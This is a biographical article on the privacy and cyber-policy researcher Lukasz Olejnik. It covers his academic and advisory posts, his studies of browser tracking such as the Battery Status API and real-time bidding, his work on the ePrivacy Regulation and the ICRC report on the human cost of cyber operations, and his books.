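# Lukasz Olejnik: career and work, from web privacy research to cyber and AI policy

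## Who Lukasz Olejnik is and the posts he has held

Lukasz Olejnik is an independent researcher and consultant who works on cybersecurity, privacy and technology policy. He is a Visiting Senior Research Fellow in the Department of War Studies at King's College London and an Invited Expert at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's technical standards. He holds a doctorate in computer science from INRIA, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, and a master's degree in information technology law (LL.M.) from the University of Edinburgh. His early research was on how websites and advertisers track people. He later advised on European privacy law and on cyberwarfare, wrote two books, and in 2025 began publishing experiments on the use of AI language models to write propaganda.

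On his website, Olejnik offers consulting and advisory work, commissioned research and independent technical reviews, but names no clients. In a 2019 blog post, *Adviser at the European Data Protection Supervisor is not about chocolate*, he also mentioned security and privacy consulting that he would not discuss in detail. He is independent in the sense that he works for himself, but he still takes commissions, and outsiders have no list of them to compare with his publications. He also takes part in W3C groups as an individual. The consortium's members are mostly companies and other organisations, but an Invited Expert like Olejnik can participate without representing one.

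Short biographies of Olejnik tend to group very different posts together. His own current biography lists the European Parliament, the European Data Protection Supervisor, CERN, the International Committee of the Red Cross, University College London, Princeton and Oxford together as past work and affiliations. King's College London lists work at CERN and a research associate post at University College London, but describes him only as "affiliated with" Princeton, Oxford and the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of humanitarian law and human rights.

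People usually supply their own biographies, so an institution's page is good evidence for the post someone held there but weak evidence for everything else it lists. Princeton, the W3C, the Red Cross, the Geneva Academy and King's each confirm the post Olejnik held with them. The evidence for his posts at CERN, University College London, Oxford, the European Parliament and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and for his Edinburgh degree, comes from his own account or from biographies published by other institutions.

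### CERN, the doctorate and an early paper in quantum physics

Neither Olejnik nor King's gives a date or job title for his time at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Placing it at the start of his career is a guess based on the order in which the biographies list things. Desbiey (2018) interviewed him for the laboratory of the French data protection authority in *What if the light sensor of your phone could hijack your web browser history?*. Olejnik said then that he had worked on security and privacy for about ten years, which means he started around 2008.

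Olejnik's early paper "Secure quantum private information retrieval using phase-encoded queries", published in *Physical Review A* in 2011, is unlike his later work. It concerns a user who wants one item from a database without letting the owner learn which, while the owner wants to reveal as little as possible about the other items. The user sends a quantum state, (|0⟩ + |*j*⟩)/√2, that combines a reference entry, 0, with the wanted entry, *j*. The owner flips the sign of every entry whose stored bit is 1 and sends the state back as (|0⟩ ± |*j*⟩)/√2. If the reference entry holds a 0, a plus sign means that the wanted bit is 0, and a minus sign means that it is 1.

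*Quantum cryptography* (2018), a review of the field that uses the phase-encoded scheme as its illustration, notes that no private query can be unconditionally secure. A designer can instead aim for a "cheat-sensitive" protocol, in which a party who cheats risks detection. The review adds that the database owner must not attack the query using entanglement, the quantum linking of two systems. Shi, Mu and colleagues (2016) had shown in *Comment on "Secure quantum private information retrieval using phase-encoded queries"* that an owner can do this, with some probability of success, by entangling a system of his own with the query and measuring it. This weakened the 2011 design's security claim, and they proposed a modified protocol to close the gap, which they say keeps the good features of the original.

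Olejnik treats his work on quantum protocols as privacy research that used physics. In the *Lukasz Olejnik & John Graham-Cumming Fireside Chat* (2021), an interview with the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, he was asked about his career and began with privacy-preserving quantum protocols, then went straight on to the web and advertising.

He did his doctoral work in Grenoble, where he belonged to INRIA's Privatics team, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). *Analysis of OpenX-Publishers Cooperation*, a short paper on online advertising auctions by Olejnik and Castelluccia, supports this by listing INRIA addresses in Grenoble for both of them. In an undated post, *Web Privacy Then and Now*, Olejnik looks back on defending his thesis ten years earlier. The post mentions his book *Propaganda*, which came out in 2024, so he cannot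 have defended much before 2014.

The thesis was about the tracking and profiling of web users. One term from that field that recurs throughout his work is browser fingerprinting, which means recognising a device by the combination of properties its browser reveals, without using a cookie (a small piece of data that a site stores in a browser to recognise it again). In his conversation with Graham-Cumming, Olejnik said that a device's IP address (its address on the network) and user agent string (a line of text containing the browser's name and version) could be enough to single out a user in 50 to perhaps 70% of cases.

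A web API is a function that a browser offers to websites, such as reading the battery level. When Olejnik spoke to Desbiey, browsers were adding such functions quickly, and he listed Bluetooth, light sensors, accelerometers and gyroscopes among those that websites could already use or soon would. Each addition lets developers build something new, but it may also give trackers one more property to read. Much of Olejnik's later measurement work starts from that problem.

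Olejnik was a research associate at University College London after his time at INRIA, or possibly overlapping with it. This was probably a paid job, since research associates at British universities are normally paid research staff and King's lists the post under work. No dates are given for it, but Princeton CITP already described it in the past tense.

### Princeton, Brussels and the W3C

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists Olejnik as an affiliate from 2017 to 2019, a looser tie than a fellowship or staff position. According to its profile of him, he was also reviewing web standards for privacy problems as a W3C Invited Expert and working at the European Parliament as a technology policy adviser on the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed EU law on the confidentiality of electronic communications.

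Olejnik says in his retrospective that he advised a Member of the European Parliament. Listing "European Parliament" as an affiliation is less exact, since it could suggest a post with the institution. He had done at least part of this work by February 2018, when he told Desbiey that he had worked on the ePrivacy regulation.

In the same period, Olejnik held his one elected office, a seat on the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a small body that reviews whether proposed standards are sound for the web as a whole. The W3C's Advisory Committee, in which each member organisation has a representative, elects most TAG members. Olejnik's contributor profile on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) dates his election to 2018. W3C (2018) already listed him as a continuing participant that April, and W3C (2020) thanked him when his term expired at the end of January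 2020, after about two years.

W3C (2019) announced a TAG of ten members, including Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and people from Apple, Google, Intel, Mozilla and Samsung. Olejnik was one of three Invited Experts. TAG members serve as individuals and do not represent their employers, so an independent researcher formally served on the same terms as an engineer from a browser maker. He concentrated on security and privacy, including a questionnaire that asks designers of a standard to consider both early on.

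The ICRC described Olejnik as a research associate at Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs. He had held the same title in London, but King's lists the London post as work and the Oxford one as an affiliation, so the title probably meant a job in London and only a connection at Oxford. He was at Oxford by 2019, when he wrote that he would try to keep the role alongside new duties in Brussels. Just Security, an American online journal of law and security policy, later referred to the Oxford role as a past one.

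### The Red Cross and the European Data Protection Supervisor

The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation in Geneva. One of its tasks is to watch over international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought and protects civilians, and has the Geneva Conventions at its core. In the late 2010s, governments were debating whether and how this law applies to cyber operations (the use of computer intrusion or disruption for military, intelligence or political ends), and the ICRC wanted technical advice on the question.

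The ICRC confirms that Olejnik was its scientific adviser on cyber warfare, with a focus on the humanitarian consequences, but gives no dates. In his 2019 post, Olejnik said he had advised the organisation within the previous year and expected some of the work to become public soon. He and Laurent Gisel published *Potential human costs of cyber operations* (2019) on the ICRC's blog on 29 May. He therefore held the role in roughly 2018 and 2019. In *ICRC report on cyberoperations*, Olejnik says that he helped to organise a meeting of experts and co-wrote the resulting report. He calls that report the public part of the job, which implies that some of his work was not public.

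Many of these roles overlapped. In 2019 he sat on the TAG, was associated with Oxford, was nearing the end of his Princeton affiliation, and consulted privately. His Red Cross work was either still under way or had just ended. He also served on the programme committees of several security and privacy events and wrote opinion pieces for *Wired* and the Council on Foreign Relations. Few of these can have been full-time jobs, and his career in those years looks more like that of a consultant with some honorary and elected roles than a succession of employers.

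In the same post, Olejnik announced that he was about to start advising the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. He looked forward to "daily out-of-the-box analysis" there, so he seems to have expected regular work rather than occasional consultation. King's College London says he advised on science and new technologies. In the January 2021 interview with Graham-Cumming, he spoke of the advising as something he used to do, and Graham-Cumming introduced him as an independent privacy researcher. The role therefore began in 2019 or soon after and had ended by the start of 2021. His descriptions of it don't make clear whether he had a staff contract.

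### Geneva Academy, Edinburgh and King's

In the summer of 2022 he became a visiting fellow at the Geneva Academy, where he was to stay until the end of the year, according to the academy's *Our New Visiting Fellow* (5 July 2022). He planned to work on the humanitarian impact of technology, including cybersecurity, AI, drones and quantum computing, and to finish a book on cybersecurity. Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a few months earlier, and he said the war made the rules of cyberwarfare immediately useful.

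Sources differ on this fellowship. King's lists it among Olejnik's past affiliations, while Just Security still describes him as a fellow of the Academy, years after the stay was due to end. His own current biography omits it, perhaps because the visit was short and he has held many posts. The omission is no reason to doubt the appointment, since the Academy itself announced it. He has most likely not held the post since 2022, which would make Just Security's description out of date.

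The sources don't give a date for Olejnik's Edinburgh LL.M. either. His Just Security biography, which already mentions his first book, lists only the doctorate, while his King's biography lists both degrees. He may therefore have taken the law degree fairly late, after most of his policy work, though an omission from a short biography is weak evidence. Olejnik says he took it to reinforce his experience across fields.

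King's College London does not say when his current visiting fellowship began, but he held it by the time of a talk there about his 2024 book. The college's notice for the event, *The return of propaganda*, gives his full title. Tim Stevens, who directs the college's Cyber Security Research Group, chaired the talk. A visiting fellow is a guest of a department, which is consistent with both King's and Olejnik still calling him independent.

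The Department of War Studies suits the subjects he now writes about. His book *Philosophy of Cybersecurity* appeared in 2023 and *Propaganda* in 2024, and his research interests at King's include digital propaganda and information operations, which are organised campaigns to change what a target population believes or does. Since 2025 he has run experiments to test how far AI can carry out such a campaign. He can do this work without the backing of a laboratory because he uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

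## Research on web tracking and its effect on browser standards

Olejnik's doctoral work started with browsing histories. In *Why Johnny Can't Browse in Peace* (2012), Olejnik, Castelluccia and Artur Janc analysed histories from 368,284 people who had visited a demonstration website. Browsers show visited links in a different colour, and at the time a web page could read that colour to test which well-known sites a visitor had opened. Of these people, 69% had a combination of detected sites that was unique in the sample, as did 97% of those with at least four detected sites. A browsing history can therefore identify someone's browser without a name or cookie, as well as reveal their interests. Participants had chosen to try a privacy demonstration, so they may not have been typical web users.

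### What advertisers learn and pay

Advertising companies can collect parts of these histories through real-time bidding, an automatic auction for advertising space that runs while a page loads. *Selling Off Privacy at Auction* (Olejnik, Tran and Castelluccia, 2014) measured what bidders could learn from the auctions and how much they paid.

When someone opens a page with ad space for sale, the browser contacts an ad exchange, such as Google's DoubleClick. The exchange sends a bid request to its bidders, which are mostly large agencies buying for smaller advertisers. The request typically contains the page's address, part of the visitor's IP address, some details of the browser and the exchange's own identifier for the visitor. Each bidder replies with a price and an ad, and the exchange shows the winner's ad, usually within a tenth of a second. Because every bidder receives the request,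 the losing bidders also learn which page the visitor opened.

To make full use of the exchange's identifier, a bidder has to link it to its own records through cookie matching. The exchange puts its identifier in an address on the bidder's site and makes the visitor's browser load that address. The browser sends the bidder's cookie with the request, so the bidder has both identifiers for the same browser and can merge the two histories.

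The team gave a Firefox plug-in to colleagues and friends, mostly researchers and students in France, and analysed 100 browsing profiles from June 2013. Facebook and the advertising company AppNexus matched cookies in 91 of them. Three large bidders could each have received an average of about 11% of a person's history through auctions, and as much as 27% for some people.

The researchers had to infer these percentages because bid requests travel between servers and are not visible in the browser. They assumed that any company that had won an auction at an exchange received all of that exchange's requests, which could overstate what one bidder saw. But they missed companies that never won and auctions that left no trace in the browser, and they thought the real leakage was potentially much higher.

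The researchers could see prices because ad exchanges often notified the winning bidder through the visitor's browser, by putting the price into a web address that the browser then loaded. About a quarter of the 156,313 prices they collected were in plain text. The average price for a thousand ads was $0.69 in the United States, $0.36 in France and $0.24 in Japan.

To find out how much a browsing history was worth, the team created artificial visitors and sent them all to the same sites. Bidders paid $0.41 per thousand ads for a visitor with no history, $0.58 for one who had browsed a single category of site, and $1.17 for one who had looked at five products on a jeweller's site. Adding a general history to the jewellery visits made almost no difference to the price, so advertisers valued a sign that someone might buy something far more than knowledge of their habits.

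The jewellery price was puzzling because the winner of most of these auctions pays only slightly more than the second-highest bid, so one keen bidder shouldn't be able to raise the price alone. The team suspected that several companies were targeting the same shopper, so they repeated the product visits while blocking most trackers other than Criteo, which had been serving the jeweller's ads. The average price fell to $0.44. Criteo still won auctions, but its competitors no longer knew about the visit to the jeweller and had no reason to bid high.

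The paper contrasts these prices, less than $0.0005 for one person's presence on one page, with an earlier study in which people valued disclosing their presence on a website at €7. The two figures measure different things. The auction price also covers showing an ad, as the researchers acknowledge, and it is low partly because the data is easy to collect. It is a poor measure of the harm that disclosure might do.

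In a follow-up study, *To bid or not to bid?*, Olejnik and Castelluccia collected 17,289 winning bids with a tool that showed users what advertisers were paying to reach them. The average was $0.0012 per ad, more than double the earlier figure, but these were real users about whom advertisers already knew a lot. Even when prices are low, such frequent auctions can disclose a great deal of data. *Going Once, Going Twice, Sold*, by the American law firm Ward and Smith, cites an Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimate that real-time bidding shares a typical US user's data 747 times a day and a typical EU user's 376 times.

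### The battery study

Olejnik's best-known measurement concerned the Battery Status API, which lets a site read a battery's charge level as a number from 0 to 1 and the seconds left until it is empty or, if it is charging, full. The API was meant to help sites save power or protect a user's work. For instance, an online word processor could save more often when the battery was low.

W3C (2014) stated in the draft standard that battery information "has minimal impact on privacy or fingerprinting", so browsers could provide it without asking the user. Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan (2017) noted in *Battery Status Not Included*, their history of the API, that the draft included no analysis to support this. Presumably a battery level seemed harmless because it reveals little about a person and soon changes.

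Olejnik studied the API with Gunes Acar, Castelluccia and Claudia Diaz. In *The leaking battery* (2015), they showed that the readings could link two visits by the same device over a short period. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laptop reports a level of 0.43 and 9,214 seconds until empty, and its owner clears all cookies and returns to the site ten seconds later. If a tracking script reads the same two values again, the tracker can infer that this is probably the same laptop, restore the old identifier and continue the old profile. A tracker with scripts on two different sites can link visits between them in the same way.

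In the team's tests, the battery readings stayed the same for about 30 seconds. Discharge times ranged from 355 to 40,277 seconds, which the team counted as 39,922 possible values. They assumed that people plug in at about 10% charge, which left 90 possible charge levels, and multiplied the two numbers to get 3,592,980 combinations.

Press reports gave a much higher number. Naked Security, in *How your battery life could be used as an undeletable cookie*, reported 14,172,310 combinations. That is exactly 355 times 39,922, so an early version of the paper probably multiplied by the shortest discharge time instead of the number of battery levels. Many of the combinations counted in even the lower figure would rarely occur, since a nearly full battery, for example, is unlikely to have only six minutes left. The researchers said the risk of long-term tracking from these readings might be negligible.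 They saw more danger over short periods, particularly in offices where many similar computers share one IP address.

Their second finding applied only to Firefox on Linux. On other systems, Firefox rounded the battery level to two decimal places, such as 0.93. On Linux, it reported the operating system's unrounded figure, such as 0.9301929625452652. The level is the battery's current energy divided by the energy it can hold when full, so a sufficiently precise value reveals a lot about the battery's capacity.

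For example, suppose that a battery's capacity is a whole number of units between 10 and 20, and that the charge left in it is also a whole number of units. A level of exactly 0.75 could mean 9 units out of 12, 12 out of 16 or 15 out of 20, so the capacity must be 12, 16 or 20. Later the level is 0.666667, which fits 8 out of 12, 10 out of 15 or 12 out of 18. Only a capacity of 12 units fits both readings.

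Real capacities have many more possible values, because Linux stores them to four decimal places, as in 42.1678 watt-hours. With so many possible charges, any realistic capacity can produce a level that rounds to 0.93, so a two-digit reading rules out almost no capacities, while a 16-digit reading rules out most of them. Additional readings narrow the list further. The team demonstrated this with 1,559 readings from one laptop. Their method failed on some other computers, possibly because processors handle decimals differently or because the system's own measurements contained errors.

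New batteries of the same model have the same nominal capacity, but they wear out at different rates, so an old battery is easier to recognise. However, in his report to Mozilla, *Round Off Navigator Battery Level on Linux* (2015), Olejnik wrote that reading the capacity "may not be a fingerprinting method with severe consequences", because the computer may update the figure after a full charge. *Battery Status Not Included* later called the recovered capacity a "static identifier", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

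Olejnik asked Mozilla to round the battery level to two decimal places on Linux too, since the extra digits had no use. Mozilla made the change in Firefox 38. Chrome had not been exposing the extra digits, but its developers capped the precision as a precaution. W3C added advice on high-precision readings to the specification. Rounding stopped sites from working out the battery's capacity, but they could still use the level and the charging and discharging times to link visits made close together.

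### Trackers in the wild and Mozilla's withdrawal

The 2015 study showed that battery tracking was possible, but gave no evidence that anyone was doing it. In January 2016, Steven Englehardt and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton crawled the million most popular websites and found two scripts, on 22 sites in total, that combined battery readings with other device properties to make a fingerprint. One script read only the charge level, while the other read everything the API offered.

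That October, the Mozilla engineer Chris Peterson (2016), in *Removing the Battery Status API?*, asked colleagues whether they could name a real website that used the API for a legitimate purpose. He cited the Princeton crawl and press coverage of Uber's finding that people with low batteries were more willing to pay higher fares. Another participant, Jonathan Kew, pointed out that the Uber article didn't accuse the company of charging those customers more and that Uber denied using battery levels this way.

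Mozilla's usage data suggested that about 6% of page loads used the API, which its engineers found surprisingly high. One engineer, Boris Zbarsky, traced a call on CNN's site to Boomerang, a library that measures web page performance. A Boomerang developer replied that the battery level was interesting in aggregate but not essential, and that they "would probably shrug" if it disappeared. On 31 October, five days after asking his question, Peterson announced that he had removed websites' access to the API in a test version of Firefox. The change reached ordinary users with Firefox 52 in March 2017. Browser add-ons kept their access.

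Some developers objected. One proposed that sites could reduce animation when the battery was low and that browsers could ask permission first, as they do for location. Zbarsky answered that trackers would then trigger permission requests on page after page, and that nobody had shown sites using the API to save power in practice. In a later comment on Mozilla's *Remove web content access to Battery API*, a developer described tablets fixed to equipment trolleys, whose full-screen display hid the battery indicator. His client wanted the page to show the battery level, so he had to use Chrome. This was a legitimate use of the API, though Mozilla had found few.

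In November 2016, Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan checked the home pages of the 50,000 most popular sites for use of the API. They found it on 841, nearly always in scripts from outside companies. Of 33 such companies, 16 used the readings for tracking, a category that included analytics and fraud detection. Eleven of those 16 used them in a device fingerprint. Eight other companies used the readings for harmless purposes, and the researchers couldn't classify the remaining nine.

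These classifications required some judgement, because outsiders can see what data a script collects but often not what the company does with it. The researchers counted Boomerang as harmless, for example, while Peterson had thought its data collection sounded like active fingerprinting.

*Browser Fingerprinting* (2019), a survey of the field, credits the 2015 team with the privacy analysis and presents the browser makers' later removal or falsification of battery readings as a response to the API's problems. Olejnik contributed most directly to the Firefox rounding fix, which he proposed. His team's work also led to Chrome's cap and the new advice in the standard.

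His influence on Mozilla's decision to withdraw the API was less direct. In the opening message, Peterson cited the Princeton crawl but did not mention the 2015 paper. Mozilla and Tor Browser developers had also discussed the privacy problem as early as 2012, and Anne van Kesteren, who took part in the 2016 discussion, said he had argued for removal before. Olejnik and his co-authors had demonstrated the problem concretely, and Englehardt and Narayanan had shown that trackers were exploiting it.

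When the Apple engineer Brady Eidson (2016) proposed removing the battery code from WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, he linked to Olejnik's blog post about the study and called the research "a strong second opinion" on Apple's existing worries. Apple had never enabled the battery API, so the removal changed nothing for Safari users. Olejnik says on his website, fairly, that some of his work "contributed to" browser functions being changed or removed.

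Chromium, the open-source code on which Chrome and many other browsers are built, kept the API. Yandex Browser, which uses the same engine, reported a full battery unless the user turned on the real readings. In an undated proposal, *Intent to Implement and Ship*, a Chromium developer suggested letting websites switch the API off for themselves and for outside components on their pages. This would help only on sites whose owners chose to switch it off.

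In February 2022, Anssi Kostiainen, an editor of the specification, announced that W3C had limited the API to secure contexts, which in practice mostly means encrypted pages. He said the change had taken a long time because the group did not want to break the many websites that used the API. Encryption prevents eavesdroppers from reading the battery data in transit, but it does not stop tracking scripts that the site itself includes. *Not Your Average App* (2022), a study of Android browsers, found that all 216 browsers on which its test worked gave websites the battery level, charging status and charging time without permission. Most of them relied on WebView, Android's built-in component for displaying web pages.

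### Light sensors, disguised trackers and W3C reviews

Olejnik was involved earlier with the ambient light sensor, which measures the brightness around a device. As a W3C Invited Expert, he helped review the proposed design, the working implementations and their source code. The review led Chrome and Firefox to address a rounding problem much like the one with the battery.

In 2017 he and Janc showed that a page could use the light sensor to learn which sites a person had visited, reviving the leak he had studied in his doctoral research. By then browsers prevented pages from reading the colour of a visited link. But a page could fill the screen with a link that appeared white if the person had visited the site and black if they hadn't, then use the sensor to detect the difference in light. The attack was slow, taking about half a second to check each link, and the flashing would be hard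 to miss. Still, neither the sensor's designers nor the people who had protected link colours had any reason to consider how the two features might interact.

Olejnik returned to large-scale measurement in *The CNAME of the Game* (2021), with Yana Dimova, Acar, Wouter Joosen and Tom Van Goethem. Many blocking tools recognise trackers by their web addresses. A website can evade these tools by creating an address under its own name, such as metrics.example.com, and using a CNAME record, an alias in the internet's naming system, to direct it to a tracking company's server. The browser then treats the tracker as part of the site. The team found this technique on almost 10% of the 10,000 most popular websites. It can also weaken security, because browsers may send cookies meant for the site's own servers to the tracker. The researchers found such leaks on 95% of the sites they tested for them.

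Much of Olejnik's W3C work has aimed to catch such problems before browsers adopt a new feature. He co-wrote and edited the TAG's security and privacy self-review questionnaire. He helped develop an existing questionnaire, since Mike West had published a version by 2015, well before Olejnik's election to the TAG. Its questions include whether a feature exposes only the minimum information it needs and how it behaves in a browser's private mode. The original battery API would have done badly on both, because it gave 16-digit readings on Linux and could have been used to link a private session to an ordinary one.

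The questionnaire could prompt designers to look for such problems but not force them to. In 2017, W3C's formal process still did not require a privacy review, though groups often did one anyway, according to Olejnik and his co-authors. They recommended also testing working implementations and then checking how websites used a function after its release.

Olejnik appears to have kept reviewing the battery API after he left the TAG. In March 2022, Kostiainen thanked a reviewer with the username "lknik", probably Olejnik, for comments on the specification and promised to involve him and other privacy experts in any further privacy-related changes.

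## Work on cyberwarfare, data protection and propaganda

While Olejnik was measuring web tracking, he also advised on a European law to restrict it. The European Commission proposed the ePrivacy Regulation in January 2017 to replace a 2002 directive on the confidentiality of electronic communications. The regulation would have applied alongside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and covered messaging apps, tracking on websites and the signals phones emit in public places.

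### The ePrivacy Regulation and the European Data Protection Supervisor

In the European Parliament, a member called the rapporteur leads work on a proposed law, and other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate for them. Olejnik says in *Technology Policy* that he worked as a technology expert with Michał Boni, the shadow rapporteur for the European People's Party, the largest group. Boni and the rapporteur, Marju Lauristin, hosted expert discussions of the draft, which Mozilla's *Engaging on e-Privacy at the European Parliament* (2017) also describes.

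Olejnik took part in all four roundtables and published his advice in *ePrivacy Roundtables*. Drawing on his own research, he first argued that the law should cover identification by any method. Trackers can recognise a browser by its fingerprint, so a law about cookies would miss much of the problem.

He also objected to an exception in Article 8 of the draft that would let operators track people's movements through their phones' wifi or Bluetooth signals, as long as they put up a sign. Airports and London's transport authority were already tracking people this way. Anyone who objected would have to switch off the device or randomise its identifiers. Olejnik argued that walking past a sign is not consent, because the GDPR does not accept silence or inactivity as consent, and that people would have no real choice once such tracking was everywhere. He expected the exception to end up before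 the EU's top court.

Olejnik recommended replacing cookie pop-ups with Do Not Track, a signal that browsers send automatically to tell websites whether a user accepts tracking. He wanted the law to name Do Not Track, since otherwise users might send made-up signals and expect websites to comply. He called this approach technology-neutral because the W3C was developing the signal, though a law that names one standard is not fully neutral. He also wanted the law to require end-to-end encryption wherever possible, so that only the sender and recipient could read a message.

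Parliament's version of the ePrivacy Regulation endorsed Do Not Track. In *Proposed amendments to ePrivacy Regulation are great*, Olejnik wrote that he was impressed by how many good suggestions had reached the rapporteur's draft. His own influence on the draft is impossible to measure because the roundtables took place under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, and because, as he acknowledged, others shared his views on encryption.

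Parliament's civil liberties committee adopted its position on the ePrivacy Regulation in October 2017, but the national governments in the Council of the EU didn't agree on theirs until February 2021, according to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI. In *Analysing the Council of the EU ePrivacy Regulation*, Olejnik judged the Council's text weaker than Parliament's. It dropped the endorsement of Do Not Track and still allowed wifi tracking, with notices at the edge of the covered area. It also expected providers to help the authorities intercept messages, which a provider of properly built end-to-end encryption cannot do. His main complaint was that browser makers were already restricting tracking cookies, so the law would be obsolete before it was adopted.

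The EU never adopted the ePrivacy Regulation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" and considered the text outdated, as Lewis Silkin's *Long-awaited ePrivacy Regulation is finally dead* (2025) reports. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The 2002 directive therefore remains in force, as Hunton's *European Commission Withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive Proposals* explains. Olejnik had been right that the text was ageing, though he had pointed to changes in browsers and advertising, while the Commission cited newer legislation.

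While at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Olejnik wrote the briefing *Quantum Computing and Cryptography* (2020) with Robert Riemann. The briefing, which does not set out official EDPS policy, explains that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects online banking and most secure web traffic. Olejnik and Riemann thought such a machine highly unlikely within ten years. But someone could collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, so they advised organisations to work out how long their data had to stay secret and, if necessary, to move early to encryption that resists quantum computers.

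### The human cost of cyber operations

The ICRC held that international humanitarian law already applied to cyber operations in armed conflict. To judge whether the law protected civilians well enough, the organisation needed to know what such operations could do to a hospital or a power grid, and why an army might use them. As a scientific adviser there, Olejnik supplied the technical side of that assessment.

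In November 2018 the ICRC brought security specialists, military cyber experts and lawyers to Geneva for three days. Olejnik and Laurent Gisel, a senior legal adviser, organised the meeting, drafted its background paper and prepared the report, *The Potential Human Cost of Cyber Operations*, published under both their names. Olejnik has called himself both its co-author and "the author", but co-author is more accurate. Much of the report summarises the views of experts it does not identify individually.

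Armies rarely disclose their cyber operations, and most attacks known at the time had happened in peacetime. The experts therefore studied the most sophisticated known attacks and considered what similar ones could do in a war. Their conclusions are risk assessments and are not based on victim counts.

Health care looked especially vulnerable. Hospitals were connecting more equipment to their networks, and a medical device may stay in use for 5 to 15 years, sometimes without any security updates. In principle, an attacker could change the radiation dose of a scanner or make an insulin pump deliver an overdose. The experts knew of no attack on health care that was intended to kill. They added that incidents were seldom investigated thoroughly, so a death caused by an attack could be mistaken for one caused by a faulty device.

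Attacks on the systems that control power and water supplies were harder to carry out. They usually required custom software, considerable expertise and anywhere from a few people to about a hundred. Electricity grids also have several sources of power, which limits the effect of losing one, though a hospital that depends on a single part of the grid could still suffer. Attacks on these control systems were developing faster than the experts had expected. The experts considered serious disruption of the internet's core services unlikely because those services have so many backups.

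Another danger was that a victim might misread an intrusion. The experts divided a cyber operation into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final action on the target. Espionage and sabotage may involve the same steps until the last phase, when the intruder either copies data or destroys it. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid may therefore assume sabotage and retaliate against what was only espionage. The report also warned that other attackers can reuse malicious code, and that attackers can break the law and deny responsibility because they are hard to identify.

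Still, the experts judged that, on the available evidence, the risk to human life did "not appear extremely high", particularly compared with the destruction that wars always cause. They also concluded that cyberattacks can distinguish between military and civilian targets, contrary to the common assumption that this is impossible because all networks are connected. Even software that spreads by itself can be programmed to damage only a particular system.

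In the ICRC's view, many of the attacks in the report would be unlawful in an armed conflict. The law forbids attacks on civilian infrastructure, and if part of a power grid becomes a military target, an army may attack only that part and must avoid excessive damage to the rest. However, "attack" has a narrower meaning in humanitarian law than in ordinary speech. The ICRC wanted governments to accept that disabling civilian infrastructure counts as an attack, but they had not agreed.

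Olejnik was more critical of a later ICRC report, *Avoiding civilian harm from military cyber operations*, which came out of another expert meeting in January 2020. It suggested that an attacker could spare civilians at a port by corrupting only the data about particular ships or containers. In *On civilian harms from military cyber operations*, Olejnik replied that the port's operators would probably shut everything down as a precaution, as Ireland's health service had recently done after a cyberattack. He claimed that the report missed this kind of knock-on effect altogether. That was unfair, since he had just quoted its example of defenders who shut down a whole power grid because they misunderstood an attack on a military base. But he was right that the report's advice about ports ignored the risk of such a shutdown.

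He also doubted a proposal, discussed at the 2018 meeting, to put digital markings on protected civilian systems. Governments often keep secret which facilities are critical, and a marking would reveal them.

### Civilians, smartphones and autonomous weapons

Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave Olejnik an example of a problem he had begun to see at the ICRC. Ukrainians could report Russian troops and missiles to their army through e-Enemy, a chatbot in the government app they also used to pay taxes and renew passports.

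In an article for *Wired*, Olejnik asked whether someone who uses a phone app to report the enemy is still legally a civilian. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Olejnik argued that having the app changes nothing, but that using it to report the enemy may make the user a lawful target for as long as the participation lasts. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the article at length in *Smartphones and Civilians in Wartime* (2022).

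Olejnik broadened the argument in *Cyberattacks, information operations, AI and lethal autonomous weapons systems challenge our realm*, a post that appears to date from 2024. He wrote that technology was outpacing the rules and blurring the line between civilians and combatants. He had in mind people with smartphones, but also technology companies that sell armies cloud computing, satellite communications or cybersecurity. Their data centres, and even their staff, could lose protection from attack without the companies realising it.

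The other technologies in the post fit this argument less well, because the dangers they pose to civilians don't make it harder to say who is a civilian. Olejnik said that information operations could contribute to violence or disrupt humanitarian work, though he admitted that cause and effect are hard to prove. With autonomous weapons, he worried about indiscriminate harm and who would be accountable for it.

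Some lawyers think the existing rule already settles the matter. In *Learning Lessons from Ukraine*, DeGroote (2025) argues that people who send information through such apps participate directly in hostilities only in exceptional cases. On that reading, most users keep their protection and the law needs no new category. But Olejnik quoted on social media a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, that reaches the opposite result under the same rule. It treats using the app as direct participation, so Russian forces could lawfully attack users they could identify.

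Both sides agree that a rule exists, which weakens the claim that technology has outpaced the law. But their disagreement supports Olejnik's practical worry, because a soldier is even less likely than a lawyer to decide correctly. *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023), from the Hague think tank HCSS, recounts a soldier's claim that his unit could shoot anyone with a phone. HCSS notes that the Russian authorities may have planted the story to excuse killings, but the story still shows how easily suspicion could spread from people who report troops to everyone who carries a phone.

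The case for new law is stronger for autonomous weapons than for cyber operations. The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General have jointly called for new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *International Committee of the Red Cross*. For cyber operations, the ICRC has mainly asked governments to agree on how existing law applies.

### Two books

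Olejnik brought much of this material together for general readers in *Philosophy of Cybersecurity*, which he wrote with the Polish entrepreneur and blogger Artur Kurasiński. It was first published in Polish as *Filozofia cyberbezpieczeństwa* (Olejnik and Kurasiński, 2022). They argue that cybersecurity now concerns the safety of whole societies as well as the protection of data and computers. "Philosophy" here means a way of thinking about threats and telling important news from noise. The book is not a treatise, as Olejnik says in *My cybersecurity book*.

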